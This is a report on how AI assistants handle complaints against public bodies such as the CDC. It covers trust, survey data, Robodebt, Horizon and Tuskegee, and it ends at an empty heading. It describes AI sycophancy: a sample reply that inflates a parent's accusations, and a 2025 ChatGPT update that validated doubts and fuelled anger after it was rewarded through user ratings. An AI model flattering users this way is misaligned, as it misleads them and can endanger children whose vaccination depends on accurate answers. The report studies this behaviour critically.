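# How AI assistants should respond to grievances against public institutions

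## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now bring them matters they would once have taken to a doctor, an official or a friend. Some bring complaints about public institutions, such as a health agency that reversed its advice or a tax office that charged the wrong amount and would not admit it. In this report, a "grievance" is a complaint that an institution has wronged the speaker or others, whether or not it is justified. Many grievances are sound, many are mistaken, and many combine a true complaint with a conclusion that does not follow from it. How an assistant should reply is partly a question of evidence (how far the institution should be believed on the matter), partly one of manners, and partly one of engineering, since companies shape an assistant's habits when they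 train it.

### A parent's message

Imagine that a parent in the United States types this into a chatbot:

> The CDC told us not to wear masks and then told us to wear them. They changed their website about vaccines and autism. When I reported my son's reaction to a vaccine, nobody ever called me back. They lie about everything, so why should I believe them about measles?

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the US public health agency. The parent is fictional, but the public events are real. The message has at least six parts, although a quick reader may see only an angry person's distrust of an agency. A reply that suits one part can be quite wrong for another.

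The claim about masks can be checked, and it is true. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised against masks for people without symptoms. On April 3, 2020, it began to recommend cloth face coverings for nearly everyone in public places where keeping a distance was difficult. Kertscher (2020) recounted this change in *To fight COVID-19, CDC now says wear masks in public*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* attributed the change to recent studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus.

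The claim about the website is also checkable and true. In November 2025 the CDC revised a vaccine safety page to suggest uncertainty over whether vaccines cause autism, as Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* reported. The American Academy of Pediatrics objected at once. Its president, Susan Kressly, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million people, that had found no link, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). The parent's objection is less clear. The parent might be angry that the CDC denied a link for years and then wavered, or that it abandoned a statement the research supports. A parent could write the same sentence with either complaint in mind, and a reply to one would confuse a parent who meant the other.

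An assistant has no records to check whether anyone returned the parent's call, but it has no particular reason to doubt the parent. The parent also doesn't say where the report went. A clinic, a local health department and a federal reporting system may have different duties to call people back, so the CDC may or may not be the body that failed.

"They lie" accuses officials of bad intent, and a change of advice is not enough to support that charge. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The CDC said it reversed its mask advice because of new evidence, and people who change their minds on new evidence have not lied. But officials were also concerned about supply. The White House had urged people without symptoms not to buy masks, hoping to ease shortages, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in KFF Health News' *After Much Debate, White House Will Recommend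 Americans Wear Cloth Masks*. Saving masks for hospitals is a respectable motive, but the parent has more of a case if officials let the public believe masks were useless when their real worry was supply. Settling that would take evidence about what particular people knew and said, which the parent does not offer.

The parent then generalises to "about everything", which three episodes, one of which may involve some other body, do not justify. The mask advice has no bearing on measles. The other two episodes may have some, since the supposed link with autism is a charge against the measles vaccine among others, and the son may have been reacting to that vaccine. The parent also expresses anger, and perhaps some fear for the son, and emotions are neither true nor false. Finally, the parent asks why anyone should believe the CDC on measles, presumably because they still have to decide about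 a vaccine for this child or a sibling.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), sorts messages in roughly this way. It gives every claim in a user's message one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. Under this scheme, the mask and website claims would be valid (or partially valid, since the parent omits the reason for the mask change), the missing call would be unverifiable, "they lie" would be unsupported or contested, and "about everything" would be invalid. Feelings and pending decisions are not claims, so the scheme doesn't cover them. When a message contains several claims, the study's grading system marks the whole reply by its most serious failure, so an assistant could deal well with the masks, the website and the phone call and still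 fail because it left "they lie about everything" unchallenged.

### Two opposite errors

Here is a reply that agrees with everything:

> You have every right to be furious. They misled you about masks, they were caught out on autism, and they ignored you when your son was hurt. An agency that behaves like this no longer deserves to be believed about measles or anything else, and you can trust your instincts.

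The reply is partly fair, because the parent does have reason to be angry. But it describes a reversal as deception and an unreturned call as deliberate neglect, and it answers the question about measles without giving any facts about the disease. Escalation means repeating a user's charge in stronger or broader terms than the evidence allows. It is easy to miss because it reads as sympathy.

And here is a reply that defends the agency:

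> The CDC is a trusted, science-based agency, and its guidance changes as the science evolves. Vaccines are safe and effective, and serious reactions are very rare. Accurate information about measles is available on the CDC website.

Most of these statements are defensible individually, but they are nearly useless as an answer to this parent. The reply mentions neither the son nor the call that never came. The parent asked whether to believe the CDC, and the reply cites the CDC's own website, which the parent has just complained about, as the reason to. Since the website's November 2025 revision, an assistant that vouched for all of it would also be vouching for wording on autism that contradicts the research.

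The agreeing reply does the most harm to people outside the conversation: a child who may go without a measles vaccine, and babies nearby who are too young to have had one. It also harms the parent, who asked a real question and got an even angrier reply. It even weakens the complaint, because an official can dismiss "you lie about everything" far more easily than "I reported a reaction in March and have heard nothing".

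The defending reply harms the parent first, because the report about the son gets no further. It also harms other families if the unreturned call is part of a pattern that nobody in charge has noticed. And the child may end up no better protected, because a parent whose concern about the son is dismissed has little reason to read on to the part about measles. The agreeing reply is probably still more dangerous for this message, but that isn't true of every grievance. When a benefits office has wrongly stopped someone's payments, an assistant that defends the office can leave that person unable to pay the rent.

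### Trust, acknowledgement and sycophancy

Institutional trust is the willingness to rely on what a public body says or does without checking it oneself. Everyone needs some of it, since few parents can review the measles literature before a clinic appointment. Trustworthiness is how competent, honest and fair the body actually is on the matter in question. Trust can fall while trustworthiness holds steady, and it can stay high after a body has stopped deserving it. For example, KFF's *Health Information and Trust* (2026) reports that trust in the CDC has fallen to its lowest since the pandemic, but that finding alone does not show whether the public is mistaken.

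Calibrated trust matches how trustworthy an institution is on each matter, so it need not be moderate. The parent could, without contradiction, rely fully on the research behind the measles vaccine, reject the revised page on autism, and think poorly of whoever handles reports of reactions. Distrust is unwarranted when it goes further than the evidence about the institution supports, as the parent's does when it extends to "everything."

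Two more terms describe how a reply can treat an accusation. Acknowledgement shows an understanding of what the person felt and went through, without judging whether the accusation is true, as in "You reported that your son had a reaction and then heard nothing, which would worry most parents." Endorsement agrees that the accusation, or the conclusion drawn from it, is true, as in "They ignored you because they have something to hide." Sentences such as "they should have called you" fall between the two. They sound like kindness, but they assert that someone had a duty to call, and whether anyone had that duty depends on where the report went.

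Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Confirming the mask reversal is not sycophantic, because the parent is right about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, and they use a separate term, inappropriate pushback, for strongly challenging a user who is right. An assistant can also be sycophantic without explicitly agreeing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a user can convey a belief through the framing of a question, such as by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. The parent's closing question conveys a belief in the same way, and an assistant that answers it without addressing the premise has in effect accepted the premise.

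### Why training can favour agreement

Developers train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no settled manner of answering. They then train it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. Part of the score usually comes from people's preferences. Raters pick the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and stands in for them during training. Training towards the replies that human or automated raters prefer is called preference training. If raters lean towards replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement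 higher, and the assistant learns to agree. Shapira and colleagues worked out that, under light training pressure, this sycophancy grows if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones on prompts that contain a false belief. The effect nearly disappears where the model already gives the same answer whatever the user believes. Sycophancy would therefore have more room to grow in answers about officials' motives than in answers about the date of a mask recommendation.

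In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The company's list of symptoms included "validating doubts, fueling anger". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, users in a small trial liked the new version and the standard test results looked good, though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

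People's liking for flattery does not fully explain why models flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three large sets of human preferences and found only a mild preference for agreeable ones. In HH-RLHF, a set from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. Accusations may be an exception. When users made invalid claims about morals or other people, the category closest to "they lie", Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured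 the less agreeable one. The preference seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and under what instructions. Separately, in the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), users rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more.

### How many people ask, and why one assistant's habits matter

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, and 18% to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about. Regular use is growing quickly. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found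 that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May, up from 17% in June 2024.

In KFF's March 2026 poll, 80% of adults had sought health advice from a doctor in the past year and 32% from AI. One in five of those AI users named trouble affording or getting care as a reason, and they may be using the chatbot in place of a doctor. Among people who had used AI for health information, 69% trusted it to be reliable, but 44% of all adults told KFF they were not confident they could tell whether a chatbot's health information was true. Another KFF poll found that people who use AI or social media for health information every week are more likely to endorse false vaccine claims, though this could easily be because people who already doubt vaccines look for information outside the clinic.

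By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Grievances may be a small share of these questions, but if only one person in a thousand complained about a public body, that would be 300,000 people a week.

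A friend who always takes your side, or always sides with the authorities, misleads only a few people. You probably know about the bias and allow for it, and other friends have different biases, so some of the errors cancel out. A widely used assistant brings much the same bias to every conversation, so its errors add up. If it tends to agree with users, they become surer of their grievances, whether or not those grievances are sound. If it tends to defend public agencies, it does so in millions of private conversations, even when the agencies are at fault. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its April update, writing that it had a responsibility to adjust with so many people depending on a single system for guidance. A company can at least correct such a bias for everyone at once, and the full rollback of that update took about 24 hours.

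## When distrust of an institution is warranted

How far the parent should distrust the CDC depends on the CDC's record, not on how many other people distrust it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture to a symposium on auditing, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on whom people trust and neglects who deserves trust. Pollsters ask about whole professions and institutions, and people answer with a general attitude. But someone with little trust in bank managers may reasonably trust a particular one. Decisions depend on these particular judgements, and popularity is poor evidence for them. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and he stole the money. Some parents in Britain and Germany distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

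O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, proposed aiming for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". If both errors are common, that is a more sensible goal than increasing trust for its own sake. It is hard to achieve because people who don't deserve trust have to hide the fact. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as audits, inspections, declared conflicts of interest and how often past claims proved true. An assistant can read a long audit report in seconds, which most complainants cannot, but it has no access to whatever the institution has kept out of it.

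*In Praise of Skepticism*, by the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022), compared people's trust in their governments with indicators of how competent, honest and impartial those governments were. A person may trust or distrust an institution, and the institution may or may not deserve trust, which gives four combinations. The names in this table come from a blog post from The Political Quarterly, but the examples are new.

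| | The body deserves trust on this matter | The body does not deserve trust on this matter |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Skeptical trust: a parent looks into the advice on measles vaccine and follows it | Compliant trust: a parent believes the revised page on autism because it is on the CDC's website |
| The person distrusts it | Cynical mistrust: a parent refuses the measles vaccine because the CDC changed its advice on masks | Skeptical mistrust: a claimant disputes a debt that the benefits office worked out wrongly |

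"Skeptical" here describes someone who checks, and checking can end in trust. A person who disbelieves every official statement will sometimes be right, but Norris reserves the word for informed predictions based on past performance and on the safeguards against dishonesty. Using surveys from more than 100 societies, Norris concludes that people commonly underestimate the risks of too much trust. This usefully corrects the habit of treating every fall in trust as a problem for communications staff. But an assistant has to assess single claims, and a score for a whole government is little help with that.

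### Competence, honesty and fairness

Norris's three qualities correspond roughly to the competence, honesty and fairness in this report's definition of trustworthiness. O'Neill's slightly different list is honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Both writers break trustworthiness into parts, which is useful in practice because evidence about one part is often a poor guide to the others, and different official claims depend on different parts.

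The parent's three complaints are about different kinds of failure. If the CDC misjudged how the coronavirus spread, that was a failure of competence, at a time when almost everyone knew little. If officials gave a medical reason to hide a worry about supply, that was a failure of honesty. An office that follows up reports from some families and ignores others is unfair, even if its scientists do excellent work. The advice on measles vaccine depends on competent research and honest reporting of it. It hardly depends on whether anybody returns phone calls, unless ignored reports lead the agency to underestimate side effects. In that case, the complaint about the call is relevant to the vaccine advice, and an assistant should be able to explain how.

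A single trustworthiness score doesn't show why an institution is untrustworthy, and it tends to lead to the wrong remedy. More training may help an incompetent office, but it will do little for one whose managers are concealing what they know.

### How Americans' trust stands

*One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that 50% of American adults trust the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. Trust had stayed close to 75% since 2022. In the latest year, it fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

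Other surveys put the level between a quarter and three-fifths. Gallup's figure comes from *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, has surveyed views of health agencies since 2021. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about federal agencies in general.

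| Survey | Design | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | 2,205 adults, online and by telephone, March 19 to April 1, 2026; margin of error 2 points | Trusts the CDC's health recommendations "somewhat" or "a great deal" | 50%, from 77% in March 2025 |
| Gallup, in Adkins | 1,000 adults by telephone, September 1 to 17, 2026, about 600 of whom got the CDC question; margin 4 points for the full sample | Rates the CDC's performance excellent or good | 26%, from 40% in 2024 |
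| KFF | 1,426 adults, online and by telephone, January 13 to 20, 2026; margin 3 points | Trusts the CDC at least "a fair amount" for vaccine information | 47%, down more than 10 points since early 2025 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,904 adults, online and by telephone, August 4 to 17, 2026; margin 3.2 points | Is confident that the CDC gives trustworthy public health information | 61%, from 72% in September 2024 |
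| AP-NORC | 1,036 adults, nearly all online, July 29 to August 10, 2026; margin 4.1 points | Trusts information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount | 44%; Republicans 49%, from 26% in 2024; Democrats 41%, from 72% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Gallup asks how well the CDC does its job, and someone who thinks it does only fairly well may still believe what it publishes about measles. Confidence has also weakened among people who still express some. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who were "very confident" in the CDC fell from 29% to 13% in two years.

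The surveys disagree on which party trusts the CDC more. Republicans trust it more by 33 points in the Harvard poll and by 12 in Gallup's, but Democrats trust it more in the summer survey, KFF (2026), by 58% to 49%. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference, since KFF found overall trust unchanged between January and the summer, and the Harvard interviews fell in between. The wording may matter, because Harvard asked about recommendations and KFF about reliable information, and a Democrat could trust the agency's case counts while rejecting its new vaccine schedule. Neither survey tested this, so an assistant should be very wary of guessing a user's politics from a complaint about the CDC, or their view of the CDC from their politics.

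People seem to judge the parts of trustworthiness separately when pollsters ask about them separately. In April 2026, 40% of respondents told KFF that they had confidence in the CDC to act without interference from outside interests, including 47% of Democrats, 38% of independents and 37% of Republicans. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 67% had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies and 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Confidence in people's own doctors and nurses has barely changed, from 88% in September 2024 to 87% in August 2026.

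### Does trust follow party or performance?

One explanation of the partisan pattern is that people trust agencies when their own party runs them. If so, the swing expresses support for a party and carries almost no information about the CDC. Another is that the CDC itself changed after January 2025 and people noticed. These explanations predict different poll results, so they can be partly tested with polls.

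There is strong evidence that party affects trust in agencies. Between Gallup's 2019 and 2021 surveys, before and after Joe Biden took office, Republicans became less positive about all 13 agencies covered by both surveys, and Democrats became more positive about most of them. The parties swapped places again in 2025, which Gallup called typical after a change of president, according to Government Executive's *Which agencies do Americans think are doing a good job?* (2025). The AP-NORC swing concerns federal information in general, including subjects unrelated to vaccines. Some of the movement also came before the CDC had changed much of its vaccine advice. By April 2025, KFF found, Democrats' trust in the CDC on vaccines had fallen to 70%, from 88% in 2023, and Republicans' trust had risen from 40% to 51%, as WYDaily's *Nonpartisan Poll Finds 'Remarkably Low' Trust in Federal Health Agencies*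 (2025) reported.

But party can't explain everything. Donald Trump was also president in 2019, when Gallup found that 64% of adults and 70% of Republicans rated the CDC's work excellent or good. Those figures imply that well over half of Democrats did too. In 2026, with Trump in office again, 20% of Democrats did. Even in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, the Harvard poll found that 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations. Their trust fell sharply over the following year. Scientific American (2026) reports that during that time the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired longtime vaccine scientists and several CDC leaders left. In Annenberg's series, confidence in the CDC fell to roughly its present level in December 2025, the same month the agency narrowed its hepatitis B recommendation for newborns.

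Comparisons between agencies support the same conclusion. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) reports that Democrats' ratings of the Postal Service did not fall in 2025, while the CDC had one of the steepest overall falls. Republicans' trust in the CDC on vaccines had fallen back to 43% in January 2026, even though their party now runs the agency, according to KFF figures that TechTarget reported.

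It is plausible that the pandemic made health agencies a partisan subject, which they weren't in 2019, so that the same change of president now produces a bigger swing. These surveys cannot rule that out. Party probably explains much of the swing's direction, and events at the agency probably explain a good part of its size and timing.

A reaction to real events can still be mistaken. Most Democrats disapproved of the changes at the CDC, while most Republicans approved. Trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66% in the Harvard poll, although the new federal leaders do not run them. Some of that drop may be unwarranted distrust carried over from federal agencies, but some may be reasonable if people know that state departments use federal data. Knowing a user's party can help an assistant understand why the user might distrust the CDC, but not whether the user is right. The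 assistant should give Democrats and Republicans the same account of the measles vaccine.

### Three cases in which the complainants were right

Official records are better evidence than polls, but they can take years to come out. In Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, large numbers of people complained for years that public bodies were wrongly accusing them. The bodies insisted they were right, and an assistant that took official statements at face value would have sided with them.

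The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to find overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. From 2015 the government divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from the reported earnings as a possible debt. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in half a year of work, then claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging would spread that money over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and the student would appear to have hidden A$500 every fortnight on benefits. Earlier checks had relied much more on staff to seek payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

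Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The scheme ran until November 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

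From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office held them liable for the money. It prosecuted more than 700 of them, largely on the basis of Horizon's own records, and some went to prison. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having the problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024.

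The Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of wrongly claiming childcare benefits. It could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. One of its systems for selecting claims to check treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. Parents who appealed often lost, because the highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

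The institutions failed in different ways. Robodebt's averaging miscalculated the income of anyone with uneven earnings, and continuing it after the legal warning was worse than incompetence. The Post Office falsely denied that Horizon could be accessed remotely. The Dutch authority was unfair even when it had correctly found an error on a form, because the penalty was far out of proportion to the error. In each country, the bodies that should have caught the mistake also depended to some extent on the institution making the accusations. Judges relied on Horizon's records because the Post Office vouched for them. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not expose its illegality, partly because the departments had not been candid about their legal advice.

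These cases are famous because the complainants turned out to be right, so they aren't evidence of how often complainants are right in general. Most debts that a benefits office claims may well be correct. But the cases can help an assistant recognize which complaints deserve a close look. A Robodebt recipient could find the fault by checking the debt notice against payslips, without taking any view on the Australian government's honesty. A sub-postmaster could ask who else had reported shortfalls and who was able to change the accounts. Complaints like these are specific, and the institution's reply ("the system says you owe it") adds no new evidence. None of the cases supports the conclusion that officials lie about everything. Developers can also use such cases to test whether an assistant would have taken the complainant seriously at the time.

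### The Tuskegee study and medical mistrust

One of the most notorious breaches of trust in American public health began in 1932, when the US Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, about 400 of whom had syphilis. Staff told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and hid the study's real purpose, which was to observe the untreated disease. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it. The CDC later took over the study, and in 1969 an expert panel it convened favoured continuing. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it.

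Anyone who distrusted the Public Health Service's honesty towards Black patients in 1972 had good reason. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) studied the effects of that distrust in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*. They compared older Black men with other groups before and after the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study, and checked whether the differences were larger closer to Macon County. They reasoned that men who lived nearer, and were more like the study's subjects, would take the news more personally. After the disclosure, these men reported more mistrust of doctors and used less medical care, and more of them died. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

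Other researchers doubt that Tuskegee matters so much. Dwayne Brandon, Lydia Isaac and Thomas LaVeist surveyed adults in Baltimore for *The Legacy of Tuskegee and Trust in Medical Care* (2005). Black respondents mistrusted medical care more than white respondents did, but they were no more likely to know about the Tuskegee study, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. The historian and physician Vanessa Northington Gamble argued in *Under the Shadow of Tuskegee* (1997) that Black Americans' mistrust is much older than 1972 and also reflects how doctors treat them now. The 2018 study's method is also open to doubt, because distance from one Alabama county may be a proxy for other changes in the South in the 1970s.

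The findings conflict less than they seem to. News of the Tuskegee study in 1972 could have kept a generation of men near Macon County away from doctors, even if knowledge of the study explains little about who mistrusts medicine in Baltimore three decades later. Families can pass on caution without explaining the reason for it. The estimated size of the effect on life expectancy depends heavily on one research design, so an assistant should not present it as settled. Nor should an assistant assume that a Black patient who complains about a hospital has Tuskegee in mind, since the complaint may be about something that happened last week.

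If Alsan and Wanamaker are even roughly right, the case is also a sad example of well-founded distrust extending too far. The men had good reason to refuse to take part in government research, but some of them died because they also avoided doctors who could have treated their high blood pressure. Their distrust wasn't foolish, because an ordinary patient in 1972 had few ways to tell which doctors were safe. Helping people make that distinction therefore has real value.

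### How far should one failure lower trust?

O'Neill is right that examples of bad conduct cannot, even in principle, prove that a person or profession is untrustworthy in general. But a failure can still be evidence of untrustworthiness, and a small calculation with illustrative numbers shows roughly how much it should count.

Suppose the parent starts with no idea whether the measles vaccine is safe enough to give, so that the odds are even, or 1 to 1. The CDC says yes. Suppose too that the CDC gets 90% of such yes-or-no questions right, whichever way the truth lies. It then says yes nine times as often when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Statisticians call this number, 9, the likelihood ratio, and they combine evidence by multiplying:

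new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The CDC's word therefore moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

The parent then remembers the reversal on masks and gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.5. This halves the odds that the CDC is right to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The parent now assumes that the CDC gets 18% of such questions wrong, up from 10%. That is a severe penalty for a change of advice about a different disease. Reliable agencies also reverse themselves when the evidence changes, and an agency that never did would be more worrying, so the fair ratio may be much closer to 1. Proof that officials had knowingly misled the public would justify a lower ratio.

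If the CDC were the only source, a drop from 90% to 82% might matter. But suppose three other bodies have independently looked into the measles vaccine, all say yes, and each answer also has 9 to 1 odds of being right. Before the reversal, the combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561 to 1. Afterward they are 4.5 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 3,280 to 1. The chance that the answer is wrong has doubled, from about 1 in 6,600 to 1 in 3,300, but it is still tiny. Even if the parent ignored the CDC completely, the odds would be 729 to 1. The parent can therefore think much less of the CDC and have almost no reason to think less of the vaccine, but this is very hard to see for a parent who believes "they lie about everything."

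The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the bodies are independent. Multiplying is correct only if, given the true answer, each body's errors are unrelated to the others'. If the three bodies merely repeated the CDC's assessment, they would add nothing, and the odds would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, as before. Real cases lie between independence and repetition. Several bodies may rely on the same studies, so that a flaw in the data misleads them all, or they may fear the same minister or depend on the same funder.

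Even a small risk of a shared failure makes agreement among the four bodies much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some shared flaw or pressure would make all four say yes whatever the truth. If the vaccine is safe, the probability that all four say yes is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it is not safe, the probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴, or about 0.0101. Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of about 65 to 1, compared with 6,561 to 1 under full independence. With a 5% chance of a shared failure, the odds are about 13 to 1. The mask reversal has a much smaller effect, lowering the odds in the 1% case from about 65 to 1 to about 59 to 1.

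An assistant should take it seriously when a parent asks "what if they are all in it together?", because the argument from agreement depends most on the organisations being independent. It is better to explain what the organisations do not share than to count how many agree. Researchers in different countries who use their own patient records and answer to different governments have fewer ways to go wrong together than four offices in one city.

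Complaints are stronger evidence when people make them independently. Suppose that a sub-postmaster's complaint is twice as likely if the software is faulty as if it is sound. One complaint is then only weak evidence of a fault. Ten complaints from people who have never spoken to one another multiply the odds of a fault by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten from people who all read the same newspaper story may add little more than one. The sub-postmasters who heard that nobody else was having trouble could not know how strong the evidence already was. An assistant that hears one grievance at a time, in private, could easily leave its users in the same position unless it looks for other reports of the same problem.

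## Which authority to rely on when official bodies change course or disagree

Until 2025, an assistant could answer most questions about childhood vaccines by repeating the CDC's advice. The states and the doctors' associations recommended nearly the same things, so the assistant's choice of source made little difference. Since then, these bodies have disagreed, and the parent's complaint about the website is part of that dispute.

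### How American vaccine advice split

On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced its page stating that vaccines do not cause autism. Pharmacy Times' *CDC’s Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* quotes the new page, which called that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying research had "not ruled out" autism as an effect of "infant vaccines". The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, but with an asterisk. A footnote said it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, CNN reported. Demetre Daskalakis, who had recently resigned as head of the CDC's immunization center, said the change took the agency's scientists completely by surprise.

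The CDC's new claims contradicted another of its own pages, on vaccines for children, where the agency still told parents that studies showed no relationship between vaccines and autism (The Washington Times, 2025). State officials called the new claims unfounded in the Illinois Department of Public Health's *IDPH Statement on CDC Website Changes* (2025), issued the next day.

The childhood schedule, which lists the vaccines the CDC recommends at each age, changed next. Many insurance rules and state laws refer to it. A committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), used to lead the yearly update. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and chose replacements. Then, on January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director bypassed the committee and approved a schedule that federal officials had drawn up themselves. According to the Congressional Research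 Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), no vaccine left the schedule, but some, including those for flu and rotavirus, went from being recommended for every child to "shared clinical decisionmaking", which leaves the choice to parents and their doctor. Together with earlier changes for COVID-19 and hepatitis B, this cut the number of diseases covered by routine recommendations from 17 to 11. The measles recommendation did not change.

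Many states had already begun to depart from federal vaccine advice. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted 22 by September 2025, most of which differed only on COVID-19. By January 20 there were 28, including the District of Columbia, and 25 of those had departed from federal advice across all childhood vaccines. By March 10 the count was 29 states and the District, including every state with a Democratic governor, according to Kiowa County Press' *29 states and DC now reject federal vaccine guidance*. Most of the states in the January count turned to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which published its own schedule. The American Academy of Family Physicians endorsed that schedule and described it as essentially the one ACIP last approved in 2024. Twelve national organisations backed it, according to AJMC, a health care journal.

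On March 16, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked the January schedule. He held that the CDC could not lawfully make such changes without ACIP, as Mosbergen (2026) explains in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*. Murphy also suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointees to the committee and set aside its votes. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government did not contest the block on the schedule and appealed only over the appointees. At the hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges doubted that Murphy had justified that part of the order. The committee had not met since March.

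The old schedule is therefore back in force, although sources date it differently. Mosbergen describes it as the July 2025 schedule, with routine vaccines for 16 diseases, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as the May 2025 schedule. They probably mean the same one. The Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* explains that the court suspended changes made after June 11, 2025, and Kennedy had ended the routine COVID-19 recommendation for healthy children on May 27.

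President Trump has kept pressing for the shorter schedule. In May 2026, the White House order *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations with Best Practices* made the officials' assessment behind that schedule "a guiding resource" for the government. A second order, on August 10, called for fewer vaccines and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. That order did not itself change the schedule or what insurers must cover, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*. Patient Care (2026) reported that a federal task force had until November 8 to submit plans for carrying it out.

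### What the research on vaccines and autism shows

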